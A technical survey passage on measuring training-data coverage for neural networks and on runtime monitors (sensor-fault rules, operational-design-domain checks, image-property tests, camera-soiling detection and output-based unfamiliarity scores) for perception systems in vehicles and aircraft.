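A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, like those in CIFAR-10, consists of 3,072 numbers. Even if engineers split the range of each number into only two intervals, dark and bright, the grid has 2³⁰⁷² cells, or about 10⁹²⁵. The 50,000 training photographs can occupy at most 50,000 of them. One second of speech at 16,000 measurements per second, split the same way, gives about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ cells, and 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10⁸⁰ sequences. The cells also don't group photographs by what they show, since shifting a photograph by one pixel usually moves it to another cell.

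The convex hull needs no grid, but it also fails when inputs have many dimensions. An input lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training example in at least one direction, and more dimensions give it more directions in which to be extreme. Suppose each input is a list of 3,072 independent numbers and the training set has 999 examples. Each number in a new input has a 2 in 1,000 chance of falling outside the range of the training examples. The chance that all 3,072 stay within their ranges is 0.998³⁰⁷², or about 0.2%. The hull is smaller than the box formed by these ranges, so it contains even fewer new inputs.

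*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem for points spread evenly in a ball with *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, a new point almost certainly lies outside the convex hull of the dataset unless the dataset has more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ examples, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

Pixels are not independent, so natural images may occupy a low-dimensional surface within the space. Balestriero and colleagues show that a curved surface can still require many examples. Even for data along a one-dimensional curve, the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve. They also tested 10, 20 or 30 numbers chosen at random from the 512 that a trained network computes from each image. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull of the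 training images for handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR and the large photograph collection ImageNet.

| Numbers kept | MNIST | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

Networks still classify most such test images correctly, so lying outside the hull is poor evidence of an error. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also finds that image classification requires significant extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space, but describes its extent as limited. An input's distance from the data may therefore be more useful than whether it lies inside the hull.

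### Counting attributes that people can name

Engineers can describe each input by attributes that people readily understand and count combinations of them, taking all attributes at once or two at a time. For road images, the attributes might be weather, time of day and road type. For speech, they might be language, accent, background noise and microphone, and for text, they might be language, topic and length. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, mention a portrait dataset whose creators controlled for lighting, age, skin tone, gender and distance from the lens.

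As with the fogged lens, full coverage of the listed attributes can hide gaps in one that nobody listed. People who know they are being photographed may pose or look different, which Goldman and Tsotsos list among the common sources of bias. A pedestrian dataset made with volunteers could fill every cell for age, clothing and weather without containing one person who was unaware of the camera. Balancing the listed attributes does not balance the others. In a study by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, a hand-picked sample of Italian towns gave unsatisfactory results for variables the selection had not controlled.

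### Measuring distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes for an input, usually the outputs of the units, or neurons, in a late layer. Inputs with similar content tend to have nearby embeddings, and the method works for sound and text if the network was trained on them. If $z(x)$ is the embedding of input *x* and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the training examples, the distance to the nearest example is

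$$D(x) = \min_i \lVert z(x) - z(x_i) \rVert$$

Engineers then collect reference inputs from the intended operation, choose a radius *r*, and define coverage as the share of reference inputs with $D(x) \le r$. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the training examples lie at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (4, 3). Reference inputs at (1, 0), (1, 1), (4, 2) and (0, 3) are 1, 1.41, 1 and 3 away from their nearest training examples. Coverage is 50% with a radius of 1, 75% with a radius of 1.5, and 100% with a radius of 3.

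One way to choose the radius is to set aside some examples from the same source as the training data and find the distance within which 95% of them have a training neighbour. If only 80% of the inputs seen in operation have a neighbour that close, the training data has a gap. A monitor can also score each input by its distance to the nearest training example while the system runs.

Coverage can also be measured by counting clusters, which doesn't require choosing a radius. An algorithm sorts the embeddings of, say, 10,000 recordings made during operation into 50 clusters, and engineers count how many clusters contain training examples. If 47 do, coverage is 94%. If the other three clusters hold only 100 of the recordings, coverage weighted by cluster size is 99%. Engineers still have to choose the number of clusters, and a situation absent from the recordings has no cluster, so it isn't counted.

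Both measures depend on what information the embedding network retains. A network trained to name objects may place a clear and a slightly foggy photograph of a car close together, because both have the same label. The distance between them then doesn't show that the dataset lacks foggy images, though counting weather labels would.

Embeddings can also show how varied a test set is. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) uses geometric diversity, $\det(VV^{\mathsf T})$, where each row of *V* is the embedding of one image. This is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Two images at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. Moving the second to (0.9, 0.1) reduces it to 0.01, and making the two identical reduces it to zero. The calculation doesn't need labels or access to the network under test.

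To test whether diverse test sets reveal more faults, the researchers first had to define a fault, since many errors share a cause. They grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault. To check the grouping, they retrained a 12-layer network on 85% of the images in one group and repeated this for ten groups. On average, the retrained network correctly classified 67% of the remaining images in that group, but only 28% of those in other groups.

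They drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared diversity with the number of faults found. For four small networks, the rank correlation was between 0.25 and 0.39 at every size. (A rank correlation of 1 means that the test sets fall in the same order on both measures, and 0 means no consistent relation.) The relation is weak, but it might help a tester choose between sets of equal size. High diversity does not show that a set covers the operational design domain (ODD), because a very diverse set can still contain no images taken at night.

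### Neuron coverage and surprise adequacy

Programmers often measure which share of a program's code their tests run. *DeepXplore* (2017) applied the idea to networks by counting neurons instead of lines of code. If $a_n(x)$ is the output of neuron *n* for input *x*, the neuron coverage of a test set *T* is

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{number of neurons with } a_n(x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \text{ in } T}{\text{number of neurons}}$$

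Two variants use the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data. *k*-section coverage divides each neuron's range into *k* equal sections and measures the share of all sections that the test set reaches. Boundary coverage measures the share of regions outside the ranges that the test set reaches, with one region below and one above for each neuron. For example, if a neuron has a training range of 0 to 10, a threshold of *t* = 0, and outputs of 1, 3 and 12 on three test inputs, it is covered in the basic sense. With *k* = 5, its section coverage is 40% because the outputs reach two of the five sections. Its boundary coverage is 50% because one output lies above the range and none below.

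These figures depend on both the network and the data, so retraining the network can change them even if the test set stays the same. They also depend heavily on the settings. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports coverage for ten networks with 5 to 54 layers. In the deepest one, the CIFAR-10 test images covered 99.95% of neurons at a threshold of 0.3 and 20.4% at a threshold of 0.9. With a low threshold, a few training inputs can be enough for full coverage, as *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) notes.

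Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, measures how much the neuron outputs for a test input differ from those for the training data. One version uses kernel density estimation and treats an input as more surprising where the training outputs are less dense. The other divides the distance from the input to the nearest training example of the predicted class by the distance from that example to the nearest training example of any other class. If these distances are 2 and 4, the surprise is 0.5. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into intervals and counts how many the test set reaches, so a test set needs both ordinary and surprising inputs to score well.

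### Whether neuron coverage tracks faults

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They then retrained each one three times with adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err, for a total of 100 networks. Neuron coverage had a correlation of −0.16 to −0.29 with a score that estimates how much an input can be altered before the network's answer changes. If anything, networks with higher coverage were slightly less robust.

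That comparison uses the same test images for every network, whereas a tester usually wants to compare test sets for one network. They also found, in a result closer to practice, that adding adversarial inputs to the test set raised its coverage, but the size of the increase did not predict how much more robust the network became after retraining on such inputs. The only significant relation was negative, for a measure that counts the most active neurons in each layer.

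Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared test sets of natural images on the same network, and repeated this for four small networks and five test set sizes. The correlation between neuron coverage and faults ranged from −0.22 to 0.29. Only 2 of the 20 correlations were statistically significant, and one would be expected by chance. The correlation between distance-based surprise coverage and faults ranged from −0.25 to 0.30.

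*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports the most favourable results. It compares 14 measures on digit images, counting different settings separately. When the number of digit classes in a test set of 800 images increased from one to ten, 11 of the 14 measures were highest for the set with all ten. The network's accuracy stayed between about 96% and 97.5%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that a set contained only one digit.

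Usman and colleagues next replaced up to 10% of 1,000 images with adversarial ones, and ten measures rose. In the last test, the network had learned from tampered training data to read any digit with a white square in the corner as a 7. As the share of images with the square grew to 10%, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 89.6%, but only five measures rose, and four fell. Basic neuron coverage did not rise at any threshold. The *k*-section and boundary measures rose in all three experiments, probably because they compare neuron outputs with the range seen in training. However, the researchers rescaled each measure by its own largest change, so a tiny rise looks as large as a big one.

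Results also differ between experiments. Sign-sign coverage is based on pairs of inputs that switch one neuron on or off, leave the rest of its layer unchanged, and switch a neuron in the next layer. In the 2022 comparison, this coverage rose with the share of adversarial digits. But *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), using 200 test sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, found a correlation of −0.54 between sign-sign coverage and the share of adversarial inputs.

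*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically examines a newer coverage criterion based on the distribution of outputs across a whole layer. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) studies how well coverage criteria work for language models, choosing which to evaluate partly by how much computation each requires.

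Defenders of neuron coverage can reply that it still helps generate tests, even if the percentage is a weak indicator of quality. For each uncovered condition, Sun and colleagues use an algorithm to search for a small change to an existing input that meets the condition. The resulting inputs expose adversarial errors.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) addresses the objection that gradient-based methods, which calculate directly how to change an input to cause an error, find more defects. It reports that retraining with these methods does not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods uncover, so the two approaches appear to find different weaknesses. This is a good reason to use coverage as a search aid, provided that someone checks whether the generated inputs belong to the ODD, but it does not justify stopping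 testing once coverage reaches a particular percentage.

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that a network may have no neuron for a feature it never learned, so a test set can reach full neuron coverage and still have the same gaps as the training data. This objection would apply even to a better measure.

### Whether any image dataset can be enough

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that, in most domains, no test set can show that a vision network is safe enough. They define the population as every image the network could receive in its task. For images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, they cite 10⁴⁰⁰ as a very conservative lower bound on the number a camera could capture. Nobody can list these images and draw from the list at random, so dataset creators instead choose classes and fill each one with whatever search engines or photographers supply.

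Let *N* be the size of the population, *n* the size of the test set, and σ² the variance of correctness over the population, which is at most 1/4. Let ρ be the correlation, over the whole population, between an image being in the test set and the network being right about it. The expected squared error of the measured accuracy is then

$$E[\rho^2] \times \frac{N-1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right) \times \sigma^2$$

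If the collection method favours easy images, ρ is positive and the measured accuracy is too high. Calculating ρ requires the network's accuracy on the images that nobody collected, so the test set alone is not enough. Without an assumption about ρ, the formula guarantees only that the typical error is at most about 50 percentage points, whatever the size of the test set.

As an illustration, Goldman and Tsotsos set ρ to about 0.1. Testing half the population would then leave an error of up to 5 points, the same as testing 100 random images. They conclude that a population of 10²⁰ images would require 5 × 10¹⁹ test images. This does not follow, because by their own bound, ρ can reach 0.1 only if the test set contains at least about 1% of the population. For a million images out of 10²⁰, ρ cannot exceed 10⁻⁷, and a value of 10⁻⁸ is enough to produce an error of 5 points.

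The corrected version is still troubling, because if the collected images are 5 points easier than those in operation, another billion images from the same process will also be 5 points easier.

The argument depends far more on how people collect the images than on how many images exist. With random sampling, the expected value of ρ² is 1/(*N* − 1), and the formula reduces to roughly σ²/*n*. A random sample of 10,000 images estimates accuracy to within about 1 percentage point with 95% confidence, whether the population contains 10²⁰ images or 10⁴⁰⁰. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that such samples are sometimes possible. For example, all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital if its X-rays change little from year to year. Applying the result to a neighbouring hospital also requires assuming that its X-rays follow the same distribution.

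If the sample is not random but engineers know how often each condition occurs in operation, they can weight the accuracy for each condition by that frequency. Suppose a network is right on 98% of daytime images and 80% of night images, and only 10% of the test images show night. The raw accuracy is 96.2%. If half of operation is at night, the weighted accuracy is 89%. This can help by correcting the imbalance between day and night, but it does not correct bias within the night images. If all of them show well-lit streets, 80% is too high an estimate of accuracy at night.

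Rare errors, like rare conditions, require many samples even when the sampling is random. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million, a developer needs to test about three million random images (three divided by the rate) without finding an error. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a limit for road vehicles of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour. By the same calculation, showing that a vehicle meets this limit would take about 300 million hours of representative driving without a failure.

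## Checking sensors and operating conditions before the network runs

Nobody can test a vehicle for 300 million hours, so a system also needs to check its inputs during operation. The simplest monitors examine only the sensor readings and the operating conditions. They need no access to the network and can reject an input before the network processes it.

### Sensor faults and the traces they leave

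Most sensor faults leave a trace in the data that a simple rule can test.

| Fault | Trace in the data | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Readings stop arriving | Limit the time since the last reading |
| Stuck value | The same reading repeats | Count identical readings in a row |
| Saturation | Readings pile up at the end of the sensor's range | Count readings at the limit |
| Noise | Readings scatter more than usual | Limit the standard deviation over a short window |
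| Bias | A constant offset from other sensors | Limit the average difference |
| Drift | An offset that grows | Limit the average difference or its trend |
| Timing error | Time stamps jump, or one signal lags another | Check the time stamps; find the lag at which the signals match best |
| Dirt on a lens | A patch stays put while the scene moves | Compare each part of the image across frames |
| Blur | Few sharp edges | Set a minimum share of edge pixels |
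| Glare | A patch of pixels at maximum brightness | Limit the share of such pixels |
| Misaligned camera | The horizon or lane markings sit in the wrong place | Compare their position with the one that the vehicle's attitude predicts |

Timing errors are easy to overlook because each reading is correct on its own. If an image reaches the network 0.2 seconds late, a car travelling at 30 m/s has already moved 6 m.

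### Range, rate-of-change and frozen-value tests

Ocean scientists have standard rules for checking sensor data. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, requires a range test and strongly recommends tests for spikes, rapid changes and flat lines. A briefing from QARTOD, the quality-control project behind these rules, also requires a check for gaps in time and suggests comparing readings from neighbouring sensors.

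A range test rejects readings outside fixed limits. The Ocean Observatories Initiative (OOI) fails any reading beyond the manufacturer's limits, and its operators can set their own limits for marking readings as suspect, according to OOI's *Quality Control*. A seasonal version uses different limits for each site and time of year, so it can flag a water temperature in February that would be normal in August.

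Limits can also come from past data. CMAR's *QC Tests & Thresholds*, from a Canadian marine research centre, sets limits at the mean plus or minus three standard deviations for variables that are roughly normally distributed. Such limits flag about 0.27% of good readings, and they don't distinguish extreme readings caused by a real heatwave from those caused by a broken thermometer.

A range test catches some faults only part of the time. Suppose a thermometer reports Fahrenheit to a system that expects Celsius and accepts readings from −40 to 60. A reading of 86 on a warm day fails the test, but a reading of 50 on a cool day passes.

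A rate-of-change test compares successive readings. The readings 20, 21, 47, 21 stay within the range, but air temperature cannot rise 26 degrees in a minute. The limit should allow for the fastest real change plus the sensor's noise. If a faulty sensor jumps from 20 to 30 and stays there, the test flags only the jump, so the monitor has to hold the alarm until another check clears it.

The frozen-value test catches faults that a range test misses, such as a thermometer stuck at 20 °C. Real readings fluctuate, so a long run of identical ones is suspicious. How long the run must be depends on the sensor's noise and resolution. With a noise of 0.5 °C and a resolution of 0.1 °C, a healthy thermometer at a steady temperature has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of giving ten identical readings in a row. If it rounds to whole degrees and the true temperature is exactly 20 °C, the chance is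 about 2%, so flagging every run of ten would raise many false alarms.

Engineers can set a monitor to ignore brief violations of a rule so that it doesn't react to every glitch. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes rules for an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera and a neural network. One rule requires the estimated heading error to stay within 10° but ignores violations shorter than 2 seconds. Another could allow no more than three of these brief violations in 20 seconds. The paper applies the rules to the network's outputs, but they also work for a sensor. Waiting 2 seconds also delays the alarm for a real fault, and an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s covers 10 m in that time.

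### Comparing a reading with other sensors or a physical model

A residual is the difference between a sensor's reading and the value expected from another sensor or a physical model. A residual test raises an alarm when this difference is larger than noise can reasonably explain. NOAA's quality-control practices include comparing readings with those from neighbouring sensors and with models.

Suppose thermometers A, B and C measure the same air. Each has independent noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 °C, and C starts to drift upward by *r* = 0.1 °C per hour. If the air stays at 20 °C, the drift would take 400 hours to push C's reading to a range limit of 60 °C. A rate-of-change test would never detect the drift, because it adds less than 0.002 °C between readings a minute apart.

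The difference between two healthy thermometers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or 0.71 °C. If the monitor raises an alarm when a difference exceeds *k* of these standard deviations, the drift alone reaches the threshold after

$$t = \frac{k\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{r}$$

| *k* | Threshold | Time for the drift to reach it | False alarms per 10,000 comparisons of two healthy thermometers |
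|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 °C | 14 hours | 455 |
| 3 | 2.12 °C | 21 hours | 27 |
| 4 | 2.83 °C | 28 hours | 0.6 |

Noise can make a single comparison cross the threshold somewhat earlier or later. Doubling the threshold from two to four standard deviations cuts false alarms by a factor of about 700, but also doubles the delay and the error that C can build up unnoticed.

Averaging makes the test more sensitive. If the monitor compares readings every minute and averages the last 25 differences, the noise falls by a factor of five, to 0.14 °C. A threshold of three standard deviations is then 0.42 °C, and the averaged difference reaches it after about 4.5 hours instead of 21. This works only if the noise is independent from one minute to the next. If sunlight warms one thermometer all afternoon, averaging doesn't remove the error, because the warming shifts every reading in the average.

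The three differences also show which thermometer is faulty. The difference between A and B stays near zero while both differences involving C grow, so the system can continue with A and B. With only two thermometers, the system could detect a fault but not identify the faulty thermometer. If A and B drift together, perhaps because they share a power supply, the test wrongly identifies C as faulty.

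A physical model can replace a second sensor of the same kind. A car travelling steadily at 20 m/s should move 20 m between two satellite position fixes taken a second apart. If the fixes are 35 m apart, the residual is 15 m. If the error in each fix has a standard deviation of 3 m, the distance between them has a standard deviation of about 4.2 m, so the residual exceeds a three-standard-deviation threshold of 12.7 m. A Kalman filter makes such comparisons continuously. It predicts the next reading from a model of the motion, corrects the prediction with the actual reading, and tracks how large the residual should be. He and colleagues mention this use of the filter but did not try it in their taxiing study.

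Redundant sensors help only if they don't fail for the same reason. Fog can blind two identical cameras at once, and both may then miss the same obstacle. A radar is less affected by fog and could still detect it. According to NHTSA, Tesla introduced its software for detecting a degraded camera view when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Such software has to recognise the problem from the camera output alone.

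### Monitoring the operational design domain

An ODD monitor compares the measured operating conditions with the limits in the specification. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, built one for a drone that stands in for an air taxi. The drone's network looks for people on the landing pad. The monitor checks four conditions:

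- height above the ground, from 20 to 50 m, because people appear smaller from higher up;
- speed, up to 10 m/s, because faster flight can blur the image;
- camera angle, within 10° of straight down;
- position, within permitted areas of an airfield, where the background is fairly uniform.

The monitor runs these checks without the image, using the position, speed and angle from the flight controller's sensors. Satellite positioning gives height relative to a mathematical model of the Earth, so the monitor subtracts the terrain height on a stored map to find the height above the ground.

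The researchers flew the drone twelve times over an airfield, with mannequins standing in for people. On six of the flights, they deliberately broke a limit, for example by flying at 80 m or tilting the camera by 45°. They labelled 587 randomly chosen images from all the flights. The network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. On the images taken within the limits, it found 87%, and 96% of its detections were correct.

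The network clearly works better inside its ODD, but the result does not show that 50 m is the right upper limit, because several violations were extreme. The network also missed 13% of the mannequins within the limits, and an ODD monitor cannot catch those errors.

Measurement error affects where the alarm threshold should be set. If the height measurement has a standard deviation of 2 m, the sensor will read below 50 m about half the time when a drone is at exactly 50 m. To detect the drone 95% of the time, the monitor has to raise the alarm at readings of 46.7 m or higher. This margin reduces the usable range.

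Some limits are hard to check because no sensor measures the condition. In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues assumed that the aircraft's position and attitude would come from satellite and inertial sensors, and checked both against the approach cone. Their specification also required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the images came with no weather data, so the ODD monitor could not check this. When they added artificial fog to the images, the recorded positions did not change, so the monitor could not detect the fog.

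Engineers sometimes monitor an easily measured condition, such as time of day, in place of the conditions that directly affect the network, such as light and shadow. In simulations of an aircraft taxiing at different times of day, He and colleagues found that the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were darker than those in the training data, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow was visible in front of the camera. A monitor could enforce these hours with a clock, but light and shadow also depend on season, cloud and runway direction, so hours established in one simulated setting may be wrong elsewhere.

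*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a way to learn a monitor that predicts, from a sequence of observations, whether the system is about to leave its ODD. This early warning could give the fallback more time, but the learned monitor needs its own testing.

### Measuring image properties

An image-property monitor reduces each image to a few numbers and checks whether they are normal for the training data. Torens and colleagues use four, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

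- Brightness is the average grey value divided by 255, the maximum.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour, also divided by 255.
- Entropy measures how evenly the image uses the 256 grey values. If *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with value *i*, entropy is $-\sum_i p(i)\log_2 p(i)$, divided by its maximum of 8. An image with a single grey value scores 0.
- Edge amount is the share of pixels that still have a value of at least 25 after a filter that responds to differences between neighbouring pixels.

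The developers compute these properties for every training image. For each property, they fit a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. They choose cut-offs, such as the values that enclose the central 99% of the distribution, and the monitor rejects any image with a property outside them. The cut-offs lie in the tails, where there are few training images and the fitted curve is least reliable, so developers should check what share of held-out images the monitor rejects.

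False alarms add up over the four properties. If each test rejects 1% of normal images and the tests are independent, the share that fails at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^4 = 3.94\%$$

If four independent tests each reject 1% of valid images, together they reject about 3.9%, which at 15 images per second is about 35 false alarms a minute. The total is lower if the properties are correlated, because the same images fail several tests, and it can never exceed 4%. Limiting each test to 0.25% guarantees a total of at most 1%. A developer who cuts off 1% at each end of every distribution rejects 2% per test and up to 8% in total.

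These figures hold only if the images in operation resemble the training images. In the runway experiment, the four-property monitor rejected 19% of the unaltered test images, which showed runways not in the training set.

For their last flight, Torens and colleagues put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so it stayed within all the numerical limits. Brightness, saturation and entropy were also similar to those of normal flights. But the edge amount was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. Blur from the tape mixes neighbouring pixels, which removes sharp differences between them but barely changes the average brightness.

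Any cut-off between 0.01 and 0.1 would have separated the two groups perfectly. However, the test used one strong blur and one airfield. A clean camera over calm water or fresh snow might also record very few edges.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, warns against relying on automatic correction. Software can brighten a dark image until its average brightness is normal, but the result may contain less information than an image that was originally bright. A monitor that measures only the corrected brightness would miss this problem, so it should also examine the original image.

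They also recommend measuring properties separately in different parts of the image when the network looks for small objects. Suppose the monitor accepts an average brightness of 0.3 to 0.6 and divides the image into 16 tiles. If glare fills one tile with a brightness of 1 and the rest are at 0.4, the average is 0.44 and the image passes, although the glare could hide an aircraft. Checking each tile catches this, but if each check wrongly rejects 1% of normal images and the checks are independent, together they would reject about 15%.

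Separate tests can also miss an unusual combination of normal values. Suppose brighter training images usually have more edges, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. In a foggy image, brightness might be two standard deviations above average and edge amount two below. Each value alone is within the central 99% of a normal distribution, which extends to 2.58 standard deviations on either side. The Mahalanobis distance, which Torens and colleagues use to assess several properties together, takes the correlation into account. For two properties measured in standard deviations from their averages, $z_1$ and $z_2$, it is

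$$D = \sqrt{\frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

The foggy image has a distance of 8.9, while an image two standard deviations above average in both properties has a distance of 2.1. A cut-off of 3.03 therefore rejects the foggy image and accepts the other one. If both properties are normally distributed, this cut-off rejects 1% of normal images.

### Detecting a dirty or damaged camera

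The position of dirt on a lens can matter more than its size. He et al. simulated a piece of dirt or an insect as a black square and moved it around the image. In many places it did not affect the aircraft's taxiing system, but the risk of failure was considerable near the horizon and in an area close to the front wheel, which the network probably uses to find the centreline. They designed a monitor that locates the obstruction, weights it by the risk there and checks that it persists. The monitor avoids stopping the aircraft for harmless dirt, but the risk map depends on how the network was trained, so engineers have to recompute it after retraining.

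Other developers train a second network to find the dirt. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) compares nine networks that classify every pixel as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. It uses 5,000 public images from WoodScape, the supplier Valeo's collection of car-camera images. The best network classified 94.0% of pixels correctly. An earlier method that classifies blocks of 4 by 4 pixels reached 87.4%, but its developers trained and tested it on the full collection of 76,448 images, so the figures are not directly comparable.

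Beránek and colleagues also found problems in the public data. Its creators had split sequences of seven or eight nearly identical frames between the training and test sets, which lets a network score well on scenes it was trained on. The researchers corrected the split before their comparison. They also found clear labelling errors in 685 images, ambiguous labels in another 519 and inconsistent ones in about 1,375. They removed such images only from the training data, so the 94.0% partly measures agreement with faulty labels. About 61% of the pixels in the collection show some soiling, far more than in normal driving, so the 94.0% also does not predict how often a clean lens would cause a false alarm.

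*VALISENS* (2025) describes a system of vehicle and roadside sensors that includes a classifier for camera faults such as dirt, ice, fogging and defective image sensors. The best of four models reached an F1 score of 0.981, averaged over the fault classes. F1 combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are correct. The developers instead chose a model with a score of 0.978 because it worked better on datasets it was not trained on.

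In a separate road test, they measured how much camera faults affect object detection. Mean average precision fell from 0.65 with a clear lens to 0.54 with a broken lens and 0.28 with a leaf covering part of the lens. Each condition had only 50 to 60 samples. The classifier was scored on stored images, so the two results do not show how many of the detector's errors an alarm would have prevented.

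Developers can test such classifiers on faults of known severity. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds simulated dirt, water blur, scratches and soiling patterns to an existing set of driving images, with three levels of severity for dirt and water. Developers can then find the severity at which a monitor first responds and compare it with the severity at which the driving network starts to fail.

The system also has to respond in time. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how long its software takes to recognise an obscured view and alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise. A high F1 score on single images does not provide either piece of information. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

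### What simple rules can prove and what they miss

An engineer can read a rule such as "reject above 50 m", test it on both sides of the limit, and prove that the program applies it to every possible reading. Dario and colleagues point out that rule-based ODD monitors can therefore be verified and certified. Experts must still examine whether 50 m is a safe limit, which they can do with flight tests. A soiling classifier is harder to verify because it is a neural network and may misclassify with high confidence a kind of dirt that was absent from its training data.

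Adding more complex checks can therefore undermine a monitor's main advantage. Cima and colleagues argue that if a monitor must be very complex to recognise faults, developers may get a more reliable system by adding that complexity to the monitored system instead. They also note that even a perfect monitor would only detect failures, and could not guarantee that the system does its job.

Separate limits on each operating condition can miss risky combinations, just as separate image tests can. The drone's limits allow 10 m/s at any height from 20 to 50 m. At 20 m, the ground moves across the image 2.5 times as fast as at 50 m, so the risk of blur is greater even though speed and height are both within their limits. Engineers can add a limit on speed divided by height, but only if they have thought of this combination.

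The biggest gap in these checks is that they don't identify what the image shows. Suppose a car's camera takes a sharp picture of an overturned lorry on a dry road at noon, and the network has never seen a lorry from below. The sensors work, the weather and position are within the ODD, and the brightness, saturation, entropy and edge amount are all normal. Shuffling the pixels at random would not change the brightness, saturation or entropy. It would change the edge amount, but that measures only how many edges there are, regardless of what they outline.

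## Scoring an input by how the network responds to it

To flag the overturned lorry, a monitor needs information about what the image contains, and the network already computes much of this while producing its output. Many monitors therefore calculate a score from the values the network computes. Most of these scores are post-hoc, meaning that developers add them to a trained network without changing its weights. This avoids retraining and, according to Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, preserves any certification the network already has.

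### Features, logits and confidences

A classifier's features are the numbers in the embedding *z* from its last hidden layer. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 of them. The output layer combines them into a raw score, or logit, for each class *k*, $f_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$, where the weights $w_k$ and bias $b_k$ come from training. The softmax turns the logits into confidences.

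Both steps lose information. ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes has 1,000 logits, so its features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without altering any logit. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them leaves every confidence unchanged. A score computed from the logits or features can therefore use information that is missing from the confidences, though some of that information may be irrelevant to whether the answer is right.

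### Scores from the output

The simplest score is one minus the network's top confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2017. It fails when the network is confident about an unfamiliar input. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained networks to read handwritten digits and tested them on 10,000 pictures of clothes. About 4,000 of the pictures received a confidence of at least 95% for some digit.

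The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as their differences:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)}$$

An input with logits (4, 1, 0) and another with logits (8, 5, 4) both have a top confidence of 0.936, because the differences between their logits are the same. Energy is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, which is −4.07 for the first input and −8.07 for the second, so the first is more suspicious. Training raises the logit of the right class on familiar examples, so unfamiliar inputs should tend to have lower logits, but this isn't guaranteed. If a faulty amplifier multiplied the first input by 10 and the classifier were linear with no constant terms, the logits would become (40, 10, 0) and the energy would fall to −40, making the input look very familiar.

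ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant published in 2018, modifies the confidence in two steps. It divides all the logits by a temperature *T* before the softmax, and it changes the input slightly in the direction that raises the top confidence:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\max}(x; T)\big)$$

The network then processes the altered input, and its new top confidence is the score. This small change should raise the confidence more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones.

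In the experiment with clothes, a temperature of 3 and a cut-off of 0.6 filtered out many of the clothes while keeping performance on digits. However, a higher temperature also lowers the confidence on digits, and developers can choose a new threshold for any score, so the temperature improves detection only if it changes how inputs rank. It can't change the ranking with two classes, but it can with three. For example, logits of (3, 1, 1) give a higher top confidence than (5, 4, −4) at *T* = 1 (0.79 against 0.73), but a lower one at *T* = 10 (0.38 against 0.43).

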